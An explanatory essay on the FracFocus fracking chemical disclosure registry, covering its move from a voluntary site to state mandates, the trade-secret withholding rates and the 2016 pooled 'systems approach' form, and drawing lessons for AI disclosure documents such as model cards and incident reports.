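# What the Fracking Chemical Registry Teaches About AI Transparency Rules

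## Fracking fluids, AI models and what disclosure rules are for

FracFocus is the online registry where American oil and gas companies report the chemicals they inject into wells. It opened in 2011 as a voluntary website, and by 2023 more than twenty states required companies to use it. For each fracking job, a company files a disclosure form listing the fluid's ingredients and each one's share of the total. Governments have begun to ask companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) for similar public documents about the data behind a model, the results of its safety tests and the harm it has caused. Most of these rules are too new to have a track record, but FracFocus has more than a decade of voluntary and compulsory reporting, which researchers have studied closely.

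### What goes down the well

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, means injecting fluid into rock at high pressure to crack it and release oil or gas. The technique dates from the late 1940s, but its use grew rapidly around 2000, when companies combined it with drilling that turns sideways to follow a layer of rock. Congress urged the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to assess the risks to drinking water. The resulting assessment, *Hydraulic Fracturing for Oil and Gas* (2016), reports that by 2015 fractured wells supplied slightly more than half of American oil and nearly 70% of American gas. Between 2000 and 2013, about 3,900 public water systems serving more than 8.6 million people had a fractured well within a mile of their water source.

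Fracking fluid is mostly a base fluid, nearly always water. The next largest part is the proppant, solid grains (usually sand) that lodge in the new cracks and hold them open. The rest is additives, which are commercial products, often mixtures of several chemicals, that companies add for purposes such as preventing corrosion, killing bacteria or reducing friction. Underhill, Allison and colleagues (2023), in *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids*, put water at more than 85% of the fluid in a typical job and chemicals at 0.5–2%. EPA's *Analysis of Hydraulic Fracturing Fluid Data from the FracFocus Chemical Disclosure Registry* (2015) found similar proportions in more than 38,000 forms for jobs between January 2011 and February 2013. The fluids were generally 88% water, 10% quartz and less than 1% additive ingredients by mass. The median form listed 14 additive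 ingredients, and the forms listed 698 different chemicals in total. Hydrochloric acid, methanol and light petroleum distillates each appeared on more than 65% of the forms.

Under 1% sounds negligible until one works out the total. Take ethylene glycol, a core ingredient of antifreeze. In 2022 its median share of the fluid was 0.004% by mass. But the median job that year used 16 million gallons of water, which weighs about 133 million pounds, and sand and chemicals bring the whole mixture to roughly 150 million. Four thousandths of one percent of that is about 6,000 pounds; Underhill and colleagues give 6,036. Nationally they count about 14.3 million pounds of ethylene glycol across 4,276 forms in 2022. (The per-job figure seems to combine a median percentage with the mass of a typical job, so multiplying it by the number of forms gives too high a total.)

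Fracking jobs have also grown larger. On the forms from 2011 to early 2013, water volumes ranged from 30,000 to 7.2 million gallons. Over the following decade, operators would have injected much more of an additive per well even if its percentage had stayed the same.

EPA concluded that fracking chemicals can reach drinking water through spills, leaky wells and careless handling of wastewater, and it identified cases of damage to drinking water at every stage of the process. It could not estimate how often this happens across the country, partly because its information about the chemicals was incomplete. Even a complete list of ingredients would not have been enough to judge the risk, because someone must also study how toxic the chemicals are. Of the 1,606 chemicals that EPA identified across the whole process, only 173 had a chronic oral toxicity value, the figure toxicologists use to judge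 the danger of swallowing a substance over a long period.

One chemical may have several names, so the FracFocus form has a field for the CAS number, the unique number that the Chemical Abstracts Service gives each chemical substance. Water's is 7732-18-5. Next to it is a free-text field for the ingredient's name, where companies have written things like "surfactant blend" and "proprietary emulsion". A toxicologist can look up a CAS number but not a description as vague as these.

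To withhold an ingredient, a company enters "proprietary" or "trade secret" in place of its CAS number. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Makers of additives object that disclosure would destroy that value by revealing their formulas to competitors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hydraulic Fracturing* (2013), a survey of disclosure law. Unlike a patented invention, a trade secret usually doesn't have to be registered, so the claim rests, at least at first, on the company's word.

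### How the job fell to the states

The obvious federal law to cover fracking was the Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974, which directs EPA to regulate the injection of fluids underground. For two decades EPA did not apply it to fracking. The Congressional Research Service's *Hydraulic Fracturing and Safe Drinking Water Act Regulatory Issues* (2015) traces the legal challenge to that position. In 1994 an environmental group, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, asked EPA to withdraw its approval of Alabama's injection program because the program did not regulate fracking for methane in coal seams. EPA refused, arguing that the Act covered only wells whose "principal function" was to put fluid underground, while the purpose of a gas well is to bring gas up. In 1997 a federal appeals court disagreed. The statute defined underground injection as putting fluids below the surface through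 a well, and the judges thought fracking clearly fit that definition.

EPA then studied fracking in coal seams. It reported in 2004 that the risk to drinking water was small, except where companies used diesel fuel, and that national regulation was unnecessary. Congress then used the Energy Policy Act of 2005 to exclude fracking fluids and proppants, except diesel fuels, from the definition of underground injection.

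The exemption removed the prospect of a federal regulator that would have collected much of the information about ingredients, although the Act had never required companies to publish it. Companies that inject other oil and gas fluids, such as waste brine, generally need a permit under the Act. They report every year and test the fluid's chemistry where the permit requires it. A second ruling in the Alabama case had put coal-seam fracking wells in the same class as the wells these companies use.

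Other federal laws filled little of the gap. Workplace rules required manufacturers to write safety data sheets for hazardous chemicals, but the sheets did not have to include CAS numbers, and companies could sometimes choose to leave out a chemical's identity. As late as March 2013, the Congressional Research Service found no federal law that required detailed information about what was in a fracturing fluid. The states wrote the rules instead, and these differed on who must report, how precisely, how soon, and what a company may withhold.

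### The AI documents

AI developers publish several kinds of document with a similar purpose. One is the model card, a short description of an AI model's purpose, performance and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists the usual contents: intended uses, predictable unintended uses, performance measurements, and descriptions of the training and test data.

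A system card is the longer report on safety tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a major AI release. The term's meaning has changed since 2022, when Meta used it for an explanation of how several models work together on one task, such as ranking posts. OpenAI came closer to the current meaning when it told NTIA that these documents should also cover the safeguards around a model, including use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse.

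A training-data summary is a public description of the data a developer used to train an AI system. California and the European Union both require one. An incident report is a notice to an authority or the public that an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm. Developers write cards and summaries when they release a product, whereas an incident report follows an unplanned event that the company may prefer not to discuss.

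Training data is the nearest thing in AI to an ingredient list, and developers have been uneven about revealing it. Meta's 2023 model card for its language model LLaMA gave the share from each source, including 67% from CCNet, a collection of web pages, and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. For the next version, LLaMA 2, Meta said only that it used a "new mix of data from publicly available sources" and that none of it came from Meta's own products. NTIA complained that differences like this make it hard to compare models, and hard to tell a developer that is hiding something from one that does not know. Datasets also have no CAS numbers, so two candid developers could describe the same collection of web pages quite differently.

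### From filing to changed conduct

Publishing a fact does not by itself make a well or a model any safer. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied eighteen policies of a type they call "targeted transparency": rules that compel organizations to publish specific facts, in a standard form, for a specific purpose. A freedom-of-information law opens government files in general. A targeted rule aims at one problem, such as dirty restaurants or discrimination in mortgage lending, and it relies on other people's reactions to push the organization toward better behavior. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, had earlier drawn the mechanism as a cycle. A rule produces new information, users take it in and act on it, and the company notices what they did and responds. For a chemical registry or a set of AI documents, that cycle can be recast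 as five links:

1. Companies file the information.
2. What they file is complete and true.
3. People who want it can find it.
4. It reaches someone who is able to act on it.
5. The company changes what it does.

Restaurant grades in Los Angeles County are the standard example of disclosure that works. Since the late 1990s, restaurants there have had to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C at the entrance. Health inspectors assign the grade, so owners cannot inflate it. Diners see it when choosing where to eat, and most can go elsewhere. Studies that Fung and colleagues collected found that under compulsory posting, revenue rose 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and fell 1% at C-grade ones. The studies also linked the grades to a 13.1% drop in hospitalizations for food-borne illness in 1998.

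Chemicals are a much harder case. Since 1983 federal rules have required American employers to tell workers about hazardous substances on the job, mainly through safety data sheets. One study found that only 51% of the sheets were even partially accurate in every section. Workers could understand about 60% of what they read, and few could change jobs or persuade a manager to use a different solvent. Yet 30% of employers in an early survey had adopted safer chemicals. The regulators had mainly workers in mind, but the sheets proved most useful to companies that wanted to know what their chemical suppliers were selling and could act on the information.

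Getting companies to file, and to file truthfully, takes enforcement. Fung and colleagues say bluntly that disclosure policies do not work without it, though advocates hope these policies can avoid the costs of ordinary regulation. The federal program for reporting factories' toxic releases carried a $25,000 penalty for each failure to report, but it did not systematically audit the numbers. Reported pollution fell substantially in the first decade, but some of the drop came from new estimating methods and changes in reporting procedure. Some companies also replaced a listed chemical with another that was not necessarily less toxic.

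Whether people can find and use the information depends on who they are. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, supporters of fracking disclosure wanted it to help doctors treat people exposed to the chemicals, researchers study health effects, and regulators and others test water for contamination. A doctor needs to identify one substance within minutes, while a researcher needs thousands of forms in a format that a computer can analyze. Anyone who wants a baseline sample from a water well has to know what to test for before the fracking starts, so a form that arrives afterward is too late.

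A disclosure rule can also change behavior without achieving its goal. Fung and colleagues distinguish between a policy that has effects and one that is effective, using nutrition labels as an example. If shoppers read the labels and switch to cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have changed what people buy but not reduced heart disease, which was their purpose. Similarly, a fracturing company that stops using a chemical because its name looks bad on a public form may or may not replace it with something safer.

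Disclosure can also be the wrong tool from the start. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) lists three situations where it is: no agreed measure exists, nobody can communicate the risk clearly, or the responsible agency lacks the capacity to oversee the system. Fracking does fairly well on the first, since a pound of methanol is the same thing on every form. AI does worse, at least on the evidence NTIA gathered in 2024.

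The public's importance to the chain is less clear than the restaurant case suggests. When Congress required factories to report toxic releases, executives at some large companies almost immediately promised cuts of as much as 90%, before the public had responded. Most home buyers and job seekers ignored the data, but legislators and regulators used it to argue for stricter rules and enforce existing ones. Fung and colleagues rate the scheme "moderately effective". *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a later article in the *California Law Review*, is more critical of environmental disclosure as a whole. It concludes that such policies often fail to change behavior, and that the most promising ones work through legal mechanisms rather than persuasion or the market.

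The two verdicts differ less than they appear to, because the toxic-release scheme seems to have worked largely through regulators and companies' fear of them. This is a problem for any rule that relies on an informed public. A diner can avoid a restaurant with a C hygiene grade, but a family living beside a gas field cannot choose a different fracturing fluid, and a person harmed by an AI system may never have chosen to use it. For them, the fourth link depends on an agency, a court or a researcher with the time to read the forms.

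## FracFocus from voluntary website to state requirement, 2011–2015

In June 2009, four years after Congress took most fracking out of the Safe Drinking Water Act, members of both houses introduced a bill to put it back. The Fracturing Responsibility and Awareness of Chemicals Act, or FRAC Act, would have required companies to disclose the chemicals in their fluids to the public, though not the exact formulas, which they would have had to give to doctors in a medical emergency. The industry opposed the bill as an unnecessary extra layer of regulation, and Congress did not act on it before the session ended. The sponsors reintroduced it on March 15, 2011, the month before FracFocus opened.

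The timing was probably deliberate. Wiseman (2013), in *The Private Role in Public Fracturing Disclosure and Regulation*, suggests that companies and state officials acted partly because of the threat of federal intervention, along with public demand and competitive pressure. EPA had added to that threat in September 2010, when it wrote to the largest fracking companies to ask what was in their fluids. The second FRAC Act died in committee.

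Two organizations of state officials set up the registry. The Ground Water Protection Council is a nonprofit whose members are state groundwater regulators. The Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission represents the governors of oil and gas states and takes some industry money. The council had passed a resolution against federal regulation of fracking in 2003, and its president made the same case to a House subcommittee in 2009. A working website gave the states evidence against the claim that only the federal government could get the chemicals disclosed.

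The Department of Energy, the industry's trade associations and the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, funded FracFocus. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Task Force Report on FracFocus 2.0* (2014) puts the budget at $527,000 in 2011 and about $1.4 million in each of the next two years. By April 2013 the department had given $1.5 million for the site. The two organizations that ran the site still held that federal and state public-records laws did not apply to them.

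A company that joined FracFocus agreed to report every well it fractured after January 1, 2011, or after its joining date if that was later. It filled in a spreadsheet for each job, which the website turned into a PDF. By November 2012, more than 200 companies had registered over 27,000 wells.

Little-known companies were much less likely to volunteer for FracFocus, according to a study of 238 fracking firms by Wang, a researcher at the think tank Resources for the Future. Most of the firms had not appeared in the news in the two years before FracFocus began, so they had little public reputation to protect. Wang concluded that an industry like this one may need a mandate.

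### How the states adopted it

The number of states requiring companies to tell the public what they were injecting rose from three at the end of 2011 to eighteen a year later, according to Anderson (2012), in *A Red Flag On Disclosure Of Hydraulic Fracturing Chemicals*, written for EDF. Many of these states did not want to build their own databases, and the number requiring companies to use FracFocus rose from two in 2011 to eight in 2012 and fourteen in 2013. Konschnik and Dayalu (2016), in *Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting*, counted 28 states with disclosure rules by 2015, 23 of which directed companies to FracFocus.

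FracFocus let state agencies short of staff hand data collection to someone else. Companies that worked in several states lobbied for it because they wanted one form instead of a dozen. Requirements still varied by state. North Dakota accepted only a FracFocus filing, due within sixty days of the job. Oklahoma let companies file with either FracFocus or the state agency, which would then post the information on FracFocus. Pennsylvania required companies to report to both the website and the state agency.

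Colorado and Pennsylvania tried to attach conditions to their use of FracFocus. Both told it to become properly searchable by January 1, 2013, but it missed the deadline. Colorado's rule then required companies to file with the state as well, but a spokesperson for the state commission seemed unaware of that requirement when Harvard researchers asked. Wiseman had warned that an industry's first solution tends to become permanent, even if it isn't the best, and can limit the agencies that adopt it. The FracFocus form, for instance, had no place to describe the soil at a well site or any water nearby, though both affect how much damage a spill would do.

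### The Harvard critique and the replies

Harvard researchers Konschnik, Holden and Shasteen published *Legal Fractures in Chemical Disclosure Laws* on April 23, 2013, when eleven states directed or allowed companies to report through FracFocus. They argued that the site failed as a way of complying with the law because of the timing of the filings, their substance, and what companies left out.

On timing, the states had deadlines and penalties. Louisiana gave companies 20 days from the completion of a well and Ohio 60, and a violation in North Dakota could cost up to $12,500 a day. But FracFocus did not notify a state when a form arrived, and the posted form did not show its filing date. To catch a late company, an official would have had to look up the well every day until the form appeared. Only Texas required companies to send the agency a copy. (Pennsylvania collected similar information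 on its own form.)

The Ground Water Protection Council responded the same day, saying that it did notify states, according to MasterResource, a free-market energy blog that criticized the Harvard team for not phoning the people who ran the site. Dundon, Abkowitz and Camp (2015) replied more fully in *The real value of FracFocus as a regulatory tool*. They surveyed regulators in twenty states and heard from fourteen. Nine answered the question about whether FracFocus notified them promptly. Four chose "very timely", one "timely" and four "other". Dundon and colleagues read this as directly contradicting the Harvard report.

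The people who ran the survey overstate how much it contradicts the Harvard team. They ran it after FracFocus had moved to a new version, so the answers cannot establish what happened in April 2013. Several states that chose "other" said they pulled the data from the site on their own schedule, which is roughly what the Harvard team said states would have to do.

The filing dates are better evidence. Konschnik and Dayalu found that companies filed more than 70% of forms late in Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi. In Colorado more than a third were late in 2012, the year the state's mandate began. In mid-2013 Colorado announced that it would start enforcing its deadlines that July, and the share of late filings fell to 5%. Konschnik told InsideClimate News, for *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?*, that the link was only a correlation, though a strong one. If the announcement caused the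 drop, Colorado was able to enforce its deadlines, and the 2013 report went too far in saying that states using FracFocus could not.

The complaint about substance began because one national form didn't match many state laws. At least six states required companies to report every chemical they deliberately added. But according to a note at the bottom of the original form, its information came from safety data sheets, which cover only chemicals classed as hazardous to workers. As a result, some Texas forms listed choline chloride as an ingredient of a product called Clay-Max, while others listed "no hazardous ingredients" for the same product. Montana wanted actual concentrations, but the form had a column only for maximums. If a company took a form down to fix a mistake and forgot about it, the site deleted the form after 90 days.

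Nobody at FracFocus reviewed the forms companies submitted, and most states did not receive them, so a company could reasonably conclude that no one would ever check its work. Software flagged a few kinds of error, such as coordinates that placed a well outside North America, but it accepted CAS numbers that did not exist. When Anderson's colleagues at EDF checked the Texas filings for July 2012, they found that 29% of the CAS numbers were not in the official registry.

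FracFocus fixed some of this in version 2.0, which became the only way to file in June 2013. It added a section for ingredients not listed on safety data sheets and a warning for badly formatted CAS numbers. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's task force still found various errors in a small sample of the new forms. The software could check a CAS number's format, but not whether the number belonged to the chemical named beside it, or to any chemical in current use. The task force recommended an independent audit to trace the figures from a company's field records to the website.

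The third complaint was that companies decided for themselves what counted as a trade secret, with no one checking, and the results were inconsistent. At least nine forms named three ingredients in a foaming agent called SuperMax and marked a fourth "proprietary". At least four others listed 22 ingredients for the same product and withheld none. Competitors could read those four forms, so the secrecy on the other nine probably protected little.

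Regulators mostly thought this complaint shouldn't be directed at FracFocus. All thirteen states that answered Dundon and colleagues' question about trade secrets were satisfied with FracFocus's approach or neutral. "We have a trade secret process – that is not FracFocus's purview," one wrote. That is fair, since FracFocus had no authority to reject a claim. But the states that did have the authority mostly weren't receiving the forms, so this answer doesn't help a reader looking at a blank line.

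The survey showed that some agencies used the site in their work. Seven of the fourteen downloaded its data into their own systems. One regulator checked it at least twice a week for companies breaking the rules, and reported that some treated the whole thing as a joke until they got a call. Another agency had used it to take action against an operator for fracking with diesel fuel without a permit. Eleven of thirteen states were satisfied or very satisfied with the site, and two were neutral. Some of these officials were probably rating a site that their own agencies helped to run through the council. Dundon and colleagues asked whether regulators found the forms useful, and the answers don't show whether the forms were accurate.

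### Three ways to count secrets

There are at least three ways to calculate a withholding rate: the share of forms with at least one secret ingredient, the share of ingredient records (single lines on a form) that are secret, or the share of the chemicals' mass that is secret. The main counts from these years use the first two.

| Count | Forms filed or jobs done | Forms with a secret | Ingredient records kept secret |
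|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | January 2011 – February 2013 | 71% | 11% |
| Secretary of Energy Advisory Board | June – December 2013 | 84% | 16% |
| Konschnik and Dayalu | 2013 – April 2015 | – | 16.5% |

EPA had the hardest job because it received the data as 39,136 separate PDFs. Its contractors wrote software to extract the text and got 36,544 usable forms containing 1,218,003 ingredient records. They then searched for terms that clearly signaled secrecy and found 239 different ones, which appeared in 129,311 records on 25,796 forms.

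The task force got its numbers from FracFocus, which by then had 12,968 forms under the new version. It warned that the numbers might be too high, because users of the data could mistake a blank field or a "less than" sign for a trade-secret claim. One company checked its own records for more than 1,500 forms and found that it had claimed secrecy for 400 of almost 58,000 chemicals, or 0.7%. It could not reproduce that figure from the FracFocus database.

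EPA's data fit both the claim that companies were hiding a tenth of the information and the claim that they were hiding most of it, because a low rate of secrecy per ingredient can produce a high rate per form. Suppose a form lists 30 ingredients and each has an independent 11% chance of being secret. The chance that all 30 are public is 0.89^30, or about 3%, so about 97% of such forms would contain at least one secret. Advocates on either side can therefore cite whichever rate supports their case.

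In fact, 71% of forms had at least one claim, well below 97%. If claims were independent, a figure of 71% would require every form to have only about 11 ingredients, but EPA's forms averaged 33 records. Some forms were much shorter than average, which must account for part of the gap. The rest of the gap means that claims cluster on certain forms. Forms with any claims averaged five each, as one would expect if some suppliers treat a whole product as secret and leave several lines on the same form blank.

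Neither measure accounts for quantity. In EPA's data for gas wells, the median concentration of hydrochloric acid was 0.078% of the fluid, and that of propargyl alcohol, which protects steel from corrosion, was 0.00007%. Withholding either chemical counts as one secret record, although the acid outweighs the alcohol about 1,100 times. This was one of several reasons the task force asked for a calculation by mass. Mass can mislead too, because a small amount of a very toxic chemical may matter more than a large amount of a mild one.

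Missing or invalid CAS numbers left a bigger gap in EPA's data than secrecy claims did. EPA could not find a valid number for 35% of the records, 430,481 in all. Even if that group includes every record with a secrecy claim, about 301,000 remain, a quarter of the total, for which no company had claimed secrecy. The 11% withholding rate therefore leaves out most of the records that a toxicologist could not have used. Some companies had left the field blank or mistyped the number. In other cases, EPA's software had probably put the text in the wrong column because the company had altered the template, but EPA could not say how often this happened. EPA also did not check whether the valid numbers were the right ones.

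### Did compulsory disclosure make things worse?

Konschnik and Dayalu analyzed 96,449 forms containing nearly two million ingredient records and compared the 16.5% withholding rate they found with EPA's earlier figure of 11%. Konschnik told Harvard Law School that they had expected the forms to become more complete as more states required them. Journalists drew the obvious conclusion that companies had been more open when disclosure was voluntary.

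The comparison can't support that much, partly because EPA's 11% baseline mixes voluntary and required disclosures. Six states (Colorado, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah) began requiring FracFocus during EPA's study period. They accounted for about 82% of the forms, some filed before the rules took effect and some after.

The group of reporting companies had changed as well. EPA's forms came from 428 operators. By January 2014 the registry had 570 reporting companies, according to slides from the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *FracFocus 2.0 Task Force Meeting* (2014). If Wang is right about who volunteered, the newcomers would have included many obscure firms that had stayed off the site while reporting was voluntary. If these firms were more secretive from the start, the average would have risen when they joined, even if no company already on the site changed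 its behavior.

The new form also asked for ingredients that companies could leave off the old one. EDF's check of ten Texas wells, a tiny sample, suggested that companies claimed secrecy for these chemicals much more often than for the ones on safety data sheets. A form like this could raise the secrecy rate even while it disclosed more chemicals. For example, if an old form lists 30 ingredients and 3 are secret, the rate is 10%. If the new form adds 6 ingredients and the company withholds 3 of them, 6 out of 36 are secret, or 17%, but the public knows the names of three more chemicals. A longer form is also more likely to contain at least one secret, which raises the share of forms that withhold something.

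According to EPA, the new version also stopped accepting ingredients without a CAS number. Some companies that had left the field blank may have started writing "proprietary" instead. EPA would not have counted a blank field as a secrecy claim, but a later researcher would have counted "proprietary" as one.

Finally, two teams produced the two rates by different methods. The earlier figure presumably had to come from EPA because the registry's bulk download, which began in May 2015, held ingredient data only from June 2013 onward. Method alone can change the result by a point or two. For example, EPA notes that the consultants who developed the FracFocus database put the share of secret ingredients at 13% in a 2014 study.

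Almost all of the increase happened within states, rather than through a shift in drilling to states with higher rates of secrecy. If every state had kept the rate that EPA found for it, the mix of states in the task force's data would have given 72% of forms with a secret, close to EPA's 71% and far below 84%. The share rose from 57% to 97% in Colorado, from 64% to 83% in North Dakota, from 48% to 63% in Pennsylvania and from 76% to 86% in Texas.

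All four had recently made FracFocus compulsory, which fits the pessimistic story. California fits it too. It had no reporting rule during EPA's study, and its share fell from 80% to 67%, although companies there had switched to the same new form. But Oklahoma had a mandate and its share fell from 68% to 66%, while Alabama, which EPA lists as having no rule, went from none of 55 forms to all 17. Because state rules took effect on different dates and the form changed everywhere at once, a researcher could in principle separate their effects by following the same companies through both changes, but none of these counts does that.

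Secrecy claims seem to have become more common, for reasons nobody has established, and compulsory disclosure does not seem to have reduced them. There was little reason to expect it would, because although the new laws required companies to report on the site, nearly all of the laws still let them claim trade secrets, and most states using FracFocus had no routine way to check those claims.

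## The 2016 change of form meant to reduce trade-secret claims

Suppliers said they kept chemicals secret to stop competitors from copying their products, so the groups that run FracFocus chose a form meant to disclose the chemicals without revealing the recipes. This form, called the systems approach, lists all the chemicals in a fracking job together without saying which additive each belongs to. It became the default in version 3.0 of the registry in April 2016. About half of new forms soon used it, but by the end of 2018 those forms were slightly more likely than the old kind to contain a trade-secret claim.

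### How pooling hides a recipe

*Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18* (Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi, 2020) explains the format using HAI-404M, a corrosion inhibitor that Halliburton sells. Its ingredients include 1-(benzyl)quinolinium chloride, isopropanol and methanol. On the traditional form, a company lists a product's ingredients with its name and purpose. A rival who reads the form can therefore learn what is in HAI-404M and, from the percentages, the rough proportions.

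On the new form, the company lists products separately from chemicals. HAI-404M still appears in the product list as a corrosion inhibitor, but the chemical list combines the ingredients of every product in the job. Surfactants and scale inhibitors often contain methanol too. If a job uses 300 pounds of methanol in the corrosion inhibitor, 500 in a surfactant and 200 in a scale inhibitor, the form shows 1,000 pounds of methanol, and a rival can't tell how much of it belongs to HAI-404M.

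Pooling protects a common solvent better than an unusual ingredient. If HAI-404M is the only corrosion inhibitor on the product list, a chemist might guess that the quinolinium salt came from it. Pooling doesn't help if the supplier's secret is that it uses a certain chemical at all, because the chemical's name is still public.

The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's task force recommended the format in 2014 and thought it carried "very low, if any, risk" of exposing a formula. Halliburton took "strong exception" to that, according to Trellis' *Baker Hughes clues reveals formerly secret frack chemicals*. The task force also wanted companies to document and attest to every secrecy claim, as Wyoming and Arkansas required. FracFocus changed only the form, and a company could still write "proprietary" instead of a CAS number.

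### The first results

Companies could already choose the systems approach in version 2.0, and the early results looked excellent. Konschnik and Dayalu, who seem to have measured the share of ingredient records withheld, found that withholding dropped four-fold when companies used it. InsideClimate News described this as a drop of more than 75%. Trickey and colleagues later calculated the share of forms that withheld at least one ingredient, and found 56% of the systems-approach forms in version 2.0 did, against 91% of traditional ones. The drop is smaller by this measure, but the two findings are compatible, because a form that goes from eight secrets to two has 75% fewer but still counts as one that withholds.

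Critics of the registry were hopeful. Soraghan's *FracFocus promises improvements in access, accuracy* (2015) reported that Konschnik, who had spent about a year working with the Ground Water Protection Council on the planned changes, expected them to make "a big difference". EDF's *FracFocus Enters the Era of Big Data* (2015) also predicted fewer trade-secret claims. The people who ran FracFocus grew more confident as the launch approached. In early 2015 they said only that the format "may result in a reduction" in claims, in the words of Ground Water Canada's *Improvements coming to fracking monitoring website* (2015). In April 2016, before version 3.0 had produced any results, FracFocus stated as fact that the format "decreases the use of trade secrets".

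This optimism was based on very few forms. Only 1,036 (1.4%) of the 73,899 version 2.0 forms that Trickey and colleagues analyzed used the systems approach. Konschnik and Dayalu's data ended a year before the switch, so it presumably included even fewer of these forms.

### What happened after the switch

Trickey and colleagues analyzed 108,137 forms for jobs from 2011 through 2018. They classed a form as withholding if a secrecy claim or an invalid CAS number hid even one ingredient. They counted forms rather than individual secrets because one hidden line, such as "surfactant mixture", may stand for several chemicals.

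Companies could still choose the traditional form after the switch, and 56% of the 34,238 forms in version 3.0 used the systems approach. Over the whole period to the end of 2018, 82% of these withheld something, compared with 89% of traditional forms. That average hides a reversal:

| Period | Systems-approach forms with a secret | Traditional forms with a secret |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.0 | 56% | 91% |
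| July–September 2016 | 76% | 93% |
| October–December 2018 | 88% | 85% |

Trickey and colleagues also followed 205 operators (the companies that run the wells) from the old version of the form to the new one. They left out operators that had tried the new format before the switch and those with fewer than five forms in either version. The rest ignored the new default, used it for some jobs or converted completely.

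| Operators | Version 2.0, traditional forms | Version 3.0, traditional forms | Version 3.0, systems-approach forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 that never switched | 98% | 95% | – |
| 122 that partly switched | 93% | 89% | 83% |
| 33 that fully switched | 92% | – | 78% |

Withholding fell by 14 points among the operators that converted fully and by 3 among those that never switched. The format could account for the 11-point difference, but the 33 full converts chose to convert, so they may have been planning to disclose more anyway. They also filed fewer than a tenth of the version 3.0 forms. The 78% averages the whole period, including the early months when the format looked best. Among the operators that partly switched, 86% of all version 3.0 forms withheld something, down 7 points.

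Operators that never switched also improved slightly, which Trickey and colleagues suggest was due to the new error messages for invalid CAS numbers. Because they counted an invalid number as withholding, a company that corrected its typing mistakes would have appeared to withhold less.

Trickey and colleagues conclude that the systems approach "has not reduced" withholding. That seems right for the registry as a whole, but their operator figures don't rule out a modest effect among the companies that converted. Their measure also can't detect a company's drop from eight secrets per form to two, so they did not directly retest Konschnik and Dayalu's result.

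The lists of chemicals are also inconclusive. In version 3.0, acrylamide, which can damage nerves, appeared on 31% of systems-approach forms and 11% of traditional ones. For naphthalene the figures were 19% and 4%. But 2-butoxyethanol and ethylene glycol appeared more often on traditional forms. Companies that chose different forms may have used different products.

### Why the early figures misled

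The most likely explanation is that the first companies to use the format were already more open than the rest. Trickey and colleagues did not test this, but it fits well with the actions of one large supplier, Baker Hughes. According to Soraghan, the company announced in April 2014 that it would stop withholding chemical names by using the systems approach. That decision would have led forms listing its products both to use the new format and to contain few trade-secret claims. Before October 2014, no quarter had more than 40 systems-approach forms.

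Suppose 100 companies each file the same number of forms. Ten are fairly open and claim a trade secret on half of their forms, while the other 90 claim one on 90% of theirs. If only the ten open companies use a new format, its withholding rate is 50%, against 90% for the old one. If the new format then becomes the default and half of the other 90 companies adopt it, its rate rises to about 83%, even though no company has changed what it discloses. The new format's actual rate was 56% before the switch and 82% after it.

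The same problem affects any optional form, because comparing two formats also compares the companies that chose them. Following the same companies before and after a change, as Trickey and colleagues did with 205 operators, is better. It is better still to see what happens when reluctant companies have to use the form.

The new format's 17-point advantage disappeared between the quarter after the switch and the end of 2018, even though its share of forms barely changed, from 49% to 51%. Early volunteers therefore can't fully explain the pattern. The withholding rate for all forms also changed little over that period, from 85% to 87%. Companies with secrets may have moved to the new form and continued to withhold them, or companies already using it may have started to claim more secrets. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

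### The same form under different laws

State figures also suggest that the form had little effect without a rule behind it. In the ten states with the most version 3.0 forms, Trickey and colleagues found a correlation of –0.12 between use of the systems approach and withholding. A correlation of –1 would mean that withholding fell in perfect step with use of the format, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Trickey and colleagues (2020) report in their *Supplementary appendix* that 87% of Wyoming's forms used the systems approach and 80% withheld something. In Texas, only 49% used it and 89% withheld something.

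Every version 3.0 form in Virginia and California used the systems approach. Companies withheld something on 49% of Virginia's 281 forms and on none of California's 370. California had required companies to report all ingredients to the state, even those they considered trade secrets. In 2016 it opened its own website, which lists products and chemicals separately.

Before California's rule took effect, about two thirds of the state's forms contained a trade-secret claim. Underhill and colleagues found claims in only eight of the 2,253 forms from 2014 through 2022, all for offshore jobs or jobs that began in December 2013. The law seems to account for most of the decline, although the pooled format may have made the law easier for suppliers to accept.

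### More secrets, or just bigger jobs?

Underhill and colleagues extended the national record to 2022 using Open-FF, an open-source project that cleans FracFocus data. They found that the share of forms with at least one trade-secret claim rose from 79.3% in 2014 to 87.5% in 2022.

Some of this rise may come from relabeling, as may have happened with version 2.0. Underhill and colleagues counted only explicit claims, so their figure would go up if a company replaced an invalid CAS number with "proprietary". Trickey and colleagues also counted invalid numbers, and they found that withholding fell from 90% of forms in version 2.0 to 85% in version 3.0.

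The increase looks much larger by mass. Companies withheld the identity of 728 million pounds of material in 2014 and 2.96 billion pounds in 2022. The paper describes this as an average increase of 43.7% a year, but its yearly totals don't support that figure. Growth at that rate would have produced about 13 billion pounds by 2022. The compound annual growth rate between the two totals is about 19%, and the simple average of the eight yearly changes is about 30%. The total fell to 385 million pounds in 2016, a year with far fewer fracking jobs, before it began to climb.

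Larger jobs account for much of the increase in secret mass. The number of jobs fell from 27,662 to 12,797, but the median job grew about six-fold, from 25 million pounds of fluid to 156 million. The average secret mass per job rose almost nine-fold, from roughly 26,000 pounds to 231,000. Secret material therefore grew by roughly 40% as a share of the fluid, much less than the fourfold increase in its total mass.

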